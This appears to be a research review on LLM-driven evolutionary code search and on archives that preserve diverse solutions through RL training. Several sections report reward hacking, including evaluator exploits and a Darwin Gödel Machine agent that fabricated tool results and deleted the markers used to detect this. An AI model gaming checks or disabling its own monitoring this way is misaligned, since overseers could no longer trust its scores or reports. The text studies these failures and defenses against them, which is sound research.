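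Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) used a language model to evolve short functions, and found new constructions for the cap set problem in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve (2025), from the same company, edits whole codebases. It improved algorithms for multiplying matrices that nobody had improved in more than 50 years. OpenEvolve is an unofficial open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program it receives. As Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, the system then repeats five steps:

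1. Choose a stored program as the parent, usually one with a high score.
2. Write a prompt containing the parent's code and the problem description, often with a few other stored programs as examples.
3. Ask the language model for an edit.
4. Run the edited program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score.

If all the programs were in one population, an early success could supply nearly every parent. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve therefore divide the programs among islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange their best members. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands of up to five programs each. They drew the parent from the top fifth by score 70% of the time and from the rest 30%. After every 50 new programs, each island copied its top 10% to its neighbours.

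Both systems also use a MAP-Elites grid. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of OpenEvolve whose two descriptors were the length of a program's code and how much its text differed from that of other programs. Neither descriptor measures what a program does, so the same algorithm could fill two cells if one copy were much longer, while two different algorithms of similar length might compete for one cell.

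### Searching without the archive

The most direct way to test an archive is to remove it and run the search again. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, where the candidates are coding agents that edit their own code while the underlying language model stays fixed. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, an agent from the archive studies its own failures on coding tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of itself.

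This archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, however badly the agent scores. It has no cells or descriptors. In the main run, it kept about half of the 80 new agents. High-scoring agents with few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but every stored agent has some chance.

Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They compared the full system with a version that always built on the best agent so far and another that always built on the latest working agent.

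| What each new agent is built from | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| (Starting agent, for comparison) | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive lowered scores by 27 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. But the version without an archive had to continue from its latest agent even when that agent was worse than its parent. Returning to the best agent each time recovered 16.7 of the 27 points and 16 of the 24. So most of the archive's benefit came from keeping the best agent, as with the evolution strategy that solved a maze and then lost the solution. The other stored agents could account for the remaining 10.3 and 8 points.

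There is some evidence that those other agents acted as stepping stones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but later led to agents that beat all their predecessors. A search that always built on the best agent would not have built on either of them at that point.

The 8-point difference on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A lucky run of the full system is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the single run of the version that built on the best agent could have been unlucky. Zhang and colleagues also used the 50 tasks to help choose the agents, so the winner's score on them overstates how good it is. The winner scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the whole Polyglot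 benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Much of the improvement was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, even though that search used no Polyglot tasks.

*Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, later repeated the comparison with more runs. They let each agent rewrite both the code that solves tasks and the procedure that produces new agents. They ran every version five times, for 100 iterations each, on two kinds of task at once, predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then tested the best agent from each run on new tasks.

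| | With archive, median (95% interval) | Without archive, median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Robot rewards | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The paper-review result is less dramatic than it looks. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues note that part of the early improvement came from learning the right format. The median without an archive was 0.0, so at least three of those five runs still scored zero at the end, perhaps for the same reason. The upper limit of 0.560 suggests that at least one run got past the problem.

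The differences were statistically significant on both tasks, but there were barely enough runs to show this. If the two versions were equally good, the one with the archive would win all five pairs of runs about 3% of the time. The version without an archive also replaced each agent with its successor, even when the successor was worse. So this comparison, like the one between the top and third rows for the Darwin Gödel Machine, measures the combined benefit of keeping many agents and keeping the best one.

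Neither experiment tested a MAP-Elites grid. They support keeping old agents available, but they don't show that sorting candidates by descriptors helps.

### Paying for the archive

An archive also adds to the cost of a search when a language model does the editing. Each prompt contains the parent program and often several others, and these programs tend to grow longer as the search proceeds. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters.

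They examined the logs of 600 searches, all using GPT-5 mini. Each of three methods (OpenEvolve and the newer EvoX and AdaEvolve) ran 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. Two of the tasks are geometric: packing circles into a square, and the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three are scheduling database transactions, planning cheap data transfers between computers (Cloudcast), and scheduling work on servers that run language models (PRISM).

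For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task from the description alone. Researchers often include such a baseline but usually give both methods the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues found that one evolutionary edit used about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, while one independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. A budget of 40 million tokens therefore covers about 1,700 OpenEvolve edits or 8,000 independent programs at 5,000 tokens each.

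They then compared the best scores with equal budgets, excluding programs that had exploited the evaluator. For evolution, they used whichever division of tokens among runs worked best. The table shows evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, with the range across the three methods.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
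| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal cost, evolution won by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of method and task, and was slightly behind on one. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify these systems is often an accounting artefact.

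In their own figures, removing the exploits reduced evolution's lead far more than counting tokens instead of programs did. AdaEvolve's apparent lead on transaction scheduling fell from 406% to 2% once the exploits were removed. With the exploits gone and both sides given the same number of programs, evolution won by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs. Counting tokens instead raised that to 12 pairs and reduced the average advantage from 9% to 7%.

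Sampling gained little from its extra attempts because its scores had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of independent programs did not raise the best score on circle packing. It raised the best score by less than half a percent on PRISM and transaction scheduling, by 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and by 3.6% on Cloudcast.

Evolution, by contrast, was still improving when the comparison stopped. Oved and colleagues could only compare budgets up to the size of their sampling pools, 28 to 48 million tokens, which covered about a fifth of the evolutionary programs they had logged. They say this window favours sampling and describe their margins as lower bounds. The gap might be larger with a larger budget.

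A margin below 5% can still matter. In a widely used version of circle packing with 26 circles, the score is the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's is 2.6358, a difference of 0.07%. A 4% advantage on a task like that could separate an ordinary answer from a record, though it might mean very little on a noisy scheduling task.

Evolution's advantage over sampling depends on the model as well as the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the two geometric tasks gave much the same results as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% across the three scheduling and transfer tasks at equal cost, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average advantage on the same three tasks was only about 2%.

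### Would the best program be enough?

Comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling tests the whole evolutionary loop. A model that writes each program from scratch has no archive, but it also has no parent program to improve and no scores to learn from. If evolution finds better programs, any of these differences could be the reason. If the two methods do equally well, a loop with an archive might still do better than the same loop without one.

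A fairer baseline for judging archives would edit programs but keep only the best one. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) propose a similar method in *Hill sampling for test-time scaling*. As Oved and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly samples edits to the best solution verified so far, and Beck and colleagues argue that this makes archives and elaborate frameworks unnecessary. Their comparison measured computing time instead of tokens, so it doesn't show which method performs better with the same number of tokens.

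In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, by contrast, building only on the best agent did worse. Both findings could be right, because an agent that rewrites itself may have to get worse before it gets better, as the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors did, while a program for a narrower problem may improve steadily under direct editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine comparison also limited each version by iterations rather than tokens, so the versions may have used different numbers of tokens.

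Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, shows that a search can do well with a simpler archive, one with islands but no MAP-Elites grid. Vesper gives each parent program to a coding agent, which can run the program, read the errors and try again before submitting, rather than asking for one edit at a time. With GPT-5.2-Codex and 40 million tokens, Vesper produced 452 programs and reached a score of 2.636 on the 26-circle problem, while OpenEvolve, with the same model and token budget, produced 1,510 programs and reached 2.541.

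These are the best scores from only two runs of each system, and the systems differ in too many ways to blame the grid for OpenEvolve's result. But a better editor evidently mattered more than the grid or the larger number of candidates. Vesper also had an option for its agents to search a database of every previous attempt, including the failures, but this used tokens and brought no clear benefit in the two runs.

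### How an exploit fills an archive

AdaEvolve's fivefold lead on transaction scheduling came from a program that scheduled three of 300 transactions. The evaluator measured throughput and didn't check whether the schedule was complete. An archive sorted by score ranks such a program first, so the search uses it as a parent and stores its offspring.

In the worst of Oved and colleagues' runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. The 69 programs all had different texts, so counting distinct programs would have suggested 69 alternatives. Descriptors based on a program's length and wording would do little to prevent this duplication, because differently worded copies of the exploit can occupy different cells.

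Islands may not confine an exploit for long, because the highest-scoring programs migrate. In a ring of five islands that send their best programs to both neighbours, an exploit could reach every island in two migrations, or about 100 programs under the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used.

Even rare exploits can affect the result of an evolutionary search, because it makes thousands of attempts and then selects the highest score. Single coding agents seldom cheated on problems with sound tests, but if one edit in 10,000 produced an exploit, 8,000 edits would have about a 55% chance of producing at least one. In transaction scheduling, only three of the 120 runs ended with a best program that left the schedule incomplete. At that rate, 40 runs would have about a 64% chance of including at least one such program, and a fivefold score would make it the overall winner.

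Other evaluators had different flaws. Cloudcast's evaluator took prices from data that the submitted program supplied, so a program could deliver everything while reporting a fraction of the real cost. In 22 of the 120 runs on PRISM, the best program answered about 2% of requests, and only an extra check on the success rate kept these programs out of the results.

Users of AlphaEvolve meet similar problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. They list diagnosing reward hacks among the tasks that slow researchers down between experiments. In earlier studies with in-house experts, the system sometimes raised its score without making progress, even though it can't edit the evaluator. For example, it returned an unexpected type of data that the evaluator handled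 badly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an exploit when Zhang and colleagues gave it a different goal. Its language model sometimes falsely reported running a tool, such as a set of tests, and made up the results. The researchers added special markers to the record of every real tool call, so any markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating one. Agents scored up to 2.0 for avoiding these imitations and using tools properly.

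Over 150 iterations, one agent reached the perfect score after only two modifications. It had been told to leave the markers alone, but it deleted the code that added them, so the researchers' check had nothing to detect even though the model could still invent tool results. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by finding and removing invented tool calls from the output.

Because this archive kept both agents, a researcher who recognised the exploit could still choose the runner-up, which had earned its score legitimately. A search that returned only its highest scorer would have returned the exploit. The archive preserved the better agent, but people had to discover that the top score was wrong.

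### A promising program that the search lost

Exploits are not the only threat to a good program. Poudel and colleagues' search method, CacheCraft, uses OpenEvolve to look for ways to save memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores data about every token it has read in the KV cache. Each candidate program scores the tokens by importance, and the model deletes the data for the lowest-scoring ones. The evaluator then tests whether the model can find information in the text.

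The best reported program combines three signals based on how much attention the model pays to each token and its neighbours. When the model discards 83% of the cache, this program scores about 91 out of 100 on a standard test. Most of that score comes from the starting program, which the researchers designed after reviewing the literature and the failures of earlier searches. Evolution added about 0.2 points by adjusting the weights.

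Poudel and colleagues also tested whether evolution could find this combination from a much weaker starting program, which used five other signals. They did five runs of 500 iterations each, and in four of them they varied the number of islands, the population size and the randomness of the model's edits. The instructions listed all 17 available signals, but no program in any of these runs used any of the three important ones. More islands didn't help, since an archive can preserve only what the model proposes, and the model kept rearranging the signals already in the code.

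They then rewrote the starting program so that its text named the extra signals. One run of 1,500 iterations, with 12 islands, found a scorer that combined exactly the right three signals. At iteration 1,073 it was the best program in the run and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the researchers' own scorer. The search did not retain it, and by iteration 1,264 the leading program was an exploit that scored 95.6, the same as a model that deletes nothing.

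The exploit deleted nothing from the model's cache. Part of each program sorts the tokens by importance and returns a fixed number from the top of the list. An edit had removed the instruction that cuts the list short, so the program returned every token. The model answered well because it still had its whole cache.

Whether the exploit displaced the honest program is unclear from Poudel and colleagues' account. They say that the exploit arose on an unrelated island. Under the replacement rule they describe, a program leaves its cell only when a higher-scoring one arrives there. The exploit may have migrated to the honest program's cell, or a slightly better honest program may have taken that cell earlier.

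The grid also described programs only by their length and differences in text, not by which signals they used, so it would not have reserved a place for the only program with the right three signals. Poudel and colleagues could still report the lost program's weights and scores, which suggests that some record of it survived outside the archive from which the search chose parents.

All of this comes from one run. Two companion runs stalled before they saved any results, and Poudel and colleagues say they can't tell whether a discovery was repeatable or lucky.

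### Keeping exploits out

The simplest remedy is to check what a program returns. Poudel and colleagues now reject any program, whatever its score, that keeps the wrong number of tokens, repeats a token or includes one from outside the text. In two of their earlier runs, the winners had used the same trick and scored 95.6 while supposedly deleting 88% of the cache. Once the researchers added the missing instruction, those programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, so the evaluator had been giving high scores to very poor programs.

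OpenEvolve also let the model edit code that was meant to be off limits. Comments in the program marked which part the model could change, but the prompt didn't mention them and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them. Poudel and colleagues propose explaining the markers to the model and rejecting any edit outside the permitted part. This would have blocked the exploit at iteration 1,264, but not an exploit written entirely within it.

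Oved and colleagues' results suggest that output checks can work well where people can define a correct output. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the geometry independently, and none of the 240 runs on those two tasks ended with an invalid program as its best. Such checks are harder to write when a task has many requirements, and each check covers only a failure that somebody has already thought of.

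Vesper looks for exploits without a complete list of possible failures. After a program passes the evaluator, a second language model reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Programs that fail this review can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on circle packing, where the reviewer flagged 7.8% of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex in one set-up and 16.6% in another. It flagged none by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The smaller model was also the reviewer, so it was judging its own programs, but its runs without review also produced no impossible scores.

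Exploits did enter the larger model's unreviewed runs, where some programs reported a sum of radii above ten billion. No valid packing of 26 circles in a unit square can exceed about 2.88, since the circles can't cover more area than the square contains. The researchers later removed scores above 3 from these runs.

The results table doesn't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that the review improved the larger model's search by keeping exploits out of the pool of parents. The best scores in the two set-ups were 2.63110 and 2.63599 with the review, and both were 2.63599 without it after the researchers removed the impossible scores. For the smaller model, which produced no exploits to catch, the review used up tokens and the best scores were lower. Each version was run only twice, so such small differences are weak evidence either way.

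The review kept exploits from being chosen as the answer, but there is no good evidence that barring them as parents of new programs led to better legitimate programs. Exploits may be unusually easy to recover from in circle packing, because a score in the billions is obviously wrong and a simple cut-off removes it. An exploit that raised the score to 2.7 would have passed that cut-off, and in that case a reviewer that could read the code would have been much more useful.

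Other precautions come before or during the search. AlphaEvolve's interface lets users test their evaluator on a trial program, and a second model looks for known weaknesses before an expensive search begins. Zhang and colleagues hid the code that checked for invented tool calls, because exploits were more frequent when the agents could see it. Exploits still occurred after the code was hidden, including the case of the agent that deleted the markers, but they were less frequent.

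### What a recorded lineage adds

If an exploit gets through, a record of each program's ancestors makes it easier to trace. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the history of the agent with the perfect score includes the edit that removed the markers. A researcher can compare that agent with its parent, find the edit and go back to a version without it. Researchers can also use the record to find descendants that may have inherited the exploit, which would be useful in a run like the one with 69 copies.

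To resume from a point before an exploit appeared, the search needs the earlier program itself, not just a record that it existed. The Darwin Gödel Machine still has that program because it stores every working agent. A MAP-Elites grid may have lost it, since each improvement overwrites the program it replaces. Keeping a full log alongside the grid would solve this. Old programs take up little space, and they use no model compute unless the search puts them in a prompt.

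Someone still has to notice the exploit, because a program's lineage shows what changed but not whether a deleted line was a sensible simplification or a way around a test. AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs in one experiment, many of them thousands of lines long, so nobody could read them all.

Oved and colleagues reduced this work by going through each run in order and checking a program only if it scored higher than the best valid program so far. This took about six checks per run instead of 200. If a program failed the check, they discarded it and kept the previous best. They recommend that evaluators record how much of the task each program completes, which would make these checks unnecessary for exploits such as the three-transaction schedule.

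Researchers who audit programs after a search can choose only among those the search produced. In three of the transaction-scheduling runs, every program near the top of the archive used the exploit, so Oved and colleagues had to exclude those runs.

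## Can an archive keep a language model's alternative solutions through training?

The Darwin Gödel Machine left its language model unchanged, so its archive only had to store programs. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so storing its old answers doesn't ensure that the model can still produce them. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) therefore uses an archive as training material. It collects different correct solutions from the model before reinforcement learning and keeps teaching the model to reproduce them during that training.

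The test used database queries. The model receives a question in English and a description of a database, and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. A program runs the query and compares the result with that of a reference query. Many questions have several correct queries. For example, to find the vets who have never treated a dog, one query can exclude every vet who appears in the table of dog treatments. Another can match each vet to their treatments in that table and keep the vets with no match.

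### Filling the archive

The model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Before any training, it wrote eight queries for each of 1,000 questions. A second language model used examples of the correct queries to list 24 general approaches, such as joining tables or nesting one query inside another. Each question has its own set of cells, and a query's cell depends on its approach and features of its structure.

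A version of MAP-Elites then looks for queries to fill more cells. It picks an approach that the question's archive doesn't yet contain, shows the untrained model a stored query that uses a different approach, and asks for a new query that uses the missing one. A correct query goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. If that cell already holds a query, the archive keeps the shorter of the two.

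After eight rounds, the model had written 72,000 queries, of which 38,139 were correct. The number of filled cells had risen from 1,132 to 2,708. Moussa and colleagues kept 1,500 of the stored queries for training. These covered 780 questions, with an average of fewer than two queries per question.

### Replaying the archive during training

The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO can reinforce a strategy only if it appears in the group of answers sampled for a question. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with 300 possible answers, including two kinds of correct answer that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that a group would contain fewer than one example on average. It recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

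EliteReplay adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = (1 − μ) × L(GRPO) + μ × L(replay), with μ = 0.05.

For one stored query, the replay loss is −log(probability of the query)/(number of tokens). Training averages this over a batch of stored queries. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives each token of a query a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if training has lowered those probabilities to 0.5. Minimising the loss pushes the probabilities back up, even if the model has stopped producing that query when sampled.

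Each of the 100 training steps used 1,024 new answers and 128 stored queries, so each stored query came up eight or nine times in total. The finished model answers questions without the archive.

### Counting strategies

Neither pass@k nor Oh and colleagues' sharpening tax can detect a lost strategy if another one still works. Moussa and colleagues instead count U@k, the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples. If a model wrote n queries for a question and cₛ of them were correct and used strategy s, then

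U@k = sum over strategies of [1 − C(n − cₛ, k)/C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model writes four queries: two correct ones that join tables, one correct one that nests queries, and one wrong one. There are six ways to pick two of the four. Five of these include a join and three include the nested query, so U@2 is 5/6 + 3/6, or about 1.33. If the third correct query had also used a join, U@2 would be 1. Pass@2 is 100% in both cases.

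A program identifies the strategy from the query's structure, without using the labels that guided the search, but it can still count minor variations as separate strategies. Moussa and colleagues list five strategies for the question about vets, but acknowledge that two of them only add parts to a third.

U@k also rises with accuracy, a problem that *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* points out for counts of this kind. Suppose a model always splits its correct answers evenly between two strategies. If its success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the expected number of different strategies in four samples rises from 0.37 to 1.37, even though the split hasn't changed.

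The second measure, retention, is the share of the untrained model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces in 128 samples. If the untrained model had four strategies for a question and the trained model uses two of them plus a new one, retention is 50%. Moussa and colleagues average this over questions for which the untrained model had at least two strategies. Even the untrained model wouldn't score 100% on a second batch of samples, because a strategy it uses on average once in 128 attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next 128.

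### Results on database queries

Moussa and colleagues trained a language model on 5,000 questions from BIRD, a collection based on real databases. They compared EliteReplay with GRPO alone and with three methods designed to preserve variety or coverage. On new BIRD questions, every method raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. With 128 attempts per question, the model trained with EliteReplay solved 74.8%, close to the 73.6% it solved before training. The model solved 73.7% with MaxRL, the next best method, and 68 to 69% with the others.

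The methods differed more in how many strategies they kept. EliteReplay averaged 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question in 128 samples, compared with 6.2 for MaxRL. It retained 62% of the untrained model's strategies, compared with 34 to 39% for the others. On Spider, a benchmark with databases the models hadn't trained on, EliteReplay retained 60% and the others 30 to 37%.

EliteReplay still narrowed the model somewhat. With up to 64 samples, the trained model produced at least as many distinct strategies as the untrained model, but it was also right twice as often on a single attempt. Without narrowing, that gain in accuracy would probably have led to clearly more strategies.

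Many of the additional strategies are also rare. Another measure in the study scores how different the structures of two random answers are, giving zero if either answer is wrong. On this measure, EliteReplay averaged 25.9% on BIRD and the best rival averaged 23.4%. Someone who samples only two queries would therefore benefit much less than someone who samples 128.

The extra variety was useful on ambiguous questions. AmbiQT is a benchmark of questions with two valid readings. For example, one question asks for the average earnings of all poker players, and the database has both a table of individual earnings and a table that already contains an average. On a sample of 500 AmbiQT questions, Moussa and colleagues counted how often 128 queries included a correct one for each reading.

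| Model | Both readings covered |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.0% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |
| Best rival | 14.2% |
| GRPO alone | 4.2% |

EliteReplay avoided much of the loss, but training still reduced coverage by ten points. The archive can't store an alternative interpretation of a question if it leads to a different answer, because the checker accepts only queries that match the reference result. Even so, storing different queries that reach the same answer seems to have helped the model keep some variety in its interpretations.

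After training on database queries with EliteReplay, the model's first-attempt accuracy on maths problems rose from 28.3% to 35.5%. With three of the other methods, it fell to between 25% and 27%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay may prevent forgetting, which could explain why accuracy didn't fall, but not why it rose by seven points.

### How much the search contributed

To find out which part of the method mattered, Moussa and colleagues replaced the archive with 1,500 correct queries from ordinary sampling, using the same budget of 72,000 attempts. They also tried fine-tuning the model on the archive and then running GRPO without replay.

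| Training on BIRD | Solved within 128 attempts | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 74.8% | 9.1 |

EliteReplay kept 6.1 more strategies than GRPO alone. Replaying ordinary samples accounts for 4.4 of these, and the quality-diversity search adds the other 1.7. Even without the search, replay kept more strategies than MaxRL. The two replay methods solved nearly the same number of questions, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about 12 of the 1,534 test questions.

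The search helped because ordinary samples mostly repeat the approaches the model uses most often. For questions where the archive and the ordinary samples each had at least two queries, a random pair used different strategies 66% of the time in the archive and 46% of the time in the ordinary samples.

Replay also had to continue throughout training. A model fine-tuned on the archive without reinforcement learning solved 74.6% of questions within 128 attempts, but no more than 37% on the first. Running GRPO afterwards raised single-attempt accuracy to 56.9% but left only 3.0 strategies. EliteReplay kept the alternatives, and its single-attempt accuracy was 52.5%, about four points lower.

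Replay has other drawbacks. The search adds about 70% to the number of answers GRPO generates in training. When Moussa and colleagues raised the replay weight μ from 0.02 to 0.15, single-attempt accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%, while the share of questions solved within 128 attempts changed little.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie try to avoid that problem by replaying a stored answer only when training has made it less likely than it was in the untrained model. If its tokens are now half as likely on average, the replay gets half its full weight. They argue that constant replay could concentrate the model on the stored answers.

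The test used six maths benchmarks and a model with half a billion parameters. Single-attempt accuracy averaged 24.9% with selective replay and 24.8% with GRPO alone, but only 21.7% with reinforcement learning plus ordinary supervised training on the same stored answers. Pass@8 was also highest with selective replay, at 46.9% against 45.4% for GRPO alone.

### What the rival methods protect

MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), protects coverage of hard questions by giving more weight to correct answers when the model rarely gets a question right. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, MaxRL gives it seven times as much weight as it would if four were correct, compared with about 2.6 times for GRPO. This helps explain why MaxRL preserved pass@128. But all correct answers in a group get the same weight, so the method doesn't favour the rarer of two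 working strategies.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a bonus according to how much it adds to the variety of its group. The bonus can protect a strategy only while that strategy still appears in the samples. It depends on an answer's meaning, not its correctness, so an unusual wrong answer can also earn it. In the paper's own tests on an arithmetic puzzle, the method raised the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions from 351 to 415, so its weaker result on database queries doesn't show that it fails on other tasks.

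The third rival method, DPH-F, comes from *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It uses forward KL to keep the model close to its original answers on questions it already solves reliably. In Moussa and colleagues' version, only 301 of the 5,000 training questions met that standard, and the method used one stored answer for each. It therefore protected existing skills on easy questions but did little to preserve alternative strategies on the rest.

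The approach may be able to do more than that version did. With such a strict standard, Li, Zhou and colleagues keep all eight sampled answers to each question, and they recommend a related divergence measure instead of forward KL. In a test with another model, they rehearsed answers to every question. That model solved 76.6% of BIRD questions within 16 attempts, slightly more than the untrained model's 75.0%, but its single-answer accuracy was lower than with GRPO. More rehearsal seems to preserve more coverage but reduce accuracy, as it did with EliteReplay.

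### What the archive can't keep

EliteReplay can store only solutions that the untrained model produces and the checker accepts. Prompting the model for unused approaches finds some rare solutions, but not those it never writes. The archive also stays fixed during training, so it misses any new strategies the model learns.

Re:Max, the method proposed in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, fills its archive during training. It keeps the first correct example of each kind of solution and replays all the kinds equally often. It can therefore preserve kinds first found during training, but it may miss a kind that disappears before it is sampled.

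The checker can also accept bad solutions, because it tests each query on one database, where a faulty query may happen to return the right result. One Spider question asks for the three highest-rated TV episodes. One of the strategies that Moussa and colleagues list as correct keeps only episodes rated above average and then takes the top three. If one episode were rated 10 and all the others 1, this query would return only one episode. An archive would store a query like that as a separate approach, and replay would then teach it to the model. Checking each query on several databases with different contents would catch more of these errors.

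EliteReplay's results come from one small model trained on one kind of task. SQL suits the method because a program can check a query and identify its structure. Moussa and colleagues expect strategies to be harder to tell apart in maths.

The evidence for replay in general is broader. The Re:Max experiments covered five kinds of task, including graph colouring and Python programs, and three models with up to 3 billion parameters, with five runs of each. Training with replay generally led to higher accuracy and more variety than the same training without it. But replay didn't always preserve the original variety; diversity fell on PantryPlan, for example.

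Much larger models also give answers with little variety. For each of 128 graphs, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct colouring in all eight attempts, but the eight answers contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. No one has tried EliteReplay or Re:Max on a model of that size.

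## When does having alternatives lead to a better choice?

A model that can still write nine different queries is useful only to someone who can tell which one to use. If people choose from an archive by the same score that guided the search, they get the highest-scoring candidate, just as they would if the search had deleted the rest. The archive may have helped the search find a better candidate, as it did in the mazes, but the other candidates don't improve the final choice. To choose better, the bridge designer needs information that her cost estimate doesn't contain.

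### How much a second signal adds

Suppose an engineer looks briefly at each of the 100 designs in an archive and rates it. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the ratings have a correlation of r with true value, the top-rated design is therefore expected to be r × 2.51 standard deviations better than one picked at random. The expected gain is 1.25 standard deviations when r is 0.5, but only 0.25 when r is 0.1.

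This calculation assumes that ratings and true values follow bell curves and that true value varies across the archive. If all 100 designs are the same truss with different bolt spacings, a gain of 1.25 standard deviations may be a negligible improvement.

The correlation also has to hold among the candidates she is choosing between. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit by Landesberg of 5,000 prompts with four answers each. A judge's overall agreement with the labels made it look much better at choosing between answers to the same prompt than it was, because much of the agreement came from differences between prompts.

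Using the engineer's rating may lead to a better design than choosing at random, but no better than choosing by estimated cost alone. Suppose the cost estimate, like the rating, has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, so that choosing by estimated cost alone gains 1.25 over a random design. Averaging the estimate with the rating raises the gain to 1.59 if their errors are independent, and to 1.39 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the engineer relied on the same faulty price list and made exactly the same errors, the gain stays at 1.25.

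### Where new information can come from

A real-world trial is often the best second signal because it doesn't depend on the proxy. The robot with the damaged leg could try some of its stored gaits to find out which still worked. Trials take time, though, so it helps to choose which candidates to test. Suppose there are 100 gaits, a trial reveals a gait's true value exactly, and there is time for ten trials. The best of ten random gaits would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If we instead tested the ten with the highest predicted values, using a rough prediction that had a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the best would be about 2.2 above average, not far below the 2.5 from testing all 100.

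The information can also come from a change in the situation, as when the port asked for more clearance. Sometimes the missing information is what a particular person wants. Ding and colleagues suggest that varied outputs could serve individual tastes instead of the average preference that a reward model usually learns. When a database question is ambiguous, the user can say which reading they meant.

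A few labelled examples can be enough to choose between alternatives if the alternatives make different predictions on them. Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can reach perfect accuracy by recognising either the animal or the background. More photographs of the same kind won't show which it has learned, but a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would.

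*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method called DivDis based on this idea. DivDis trains a neural network with several output heads, each a separate classifier that must fit the labelled training data. Training also uses unlabelled images from the new setting and pushes the heads' predictions on them towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work as well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. DivDis then obtains labels for the images on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

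In one test, the researchers arranged the training photographs so that every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

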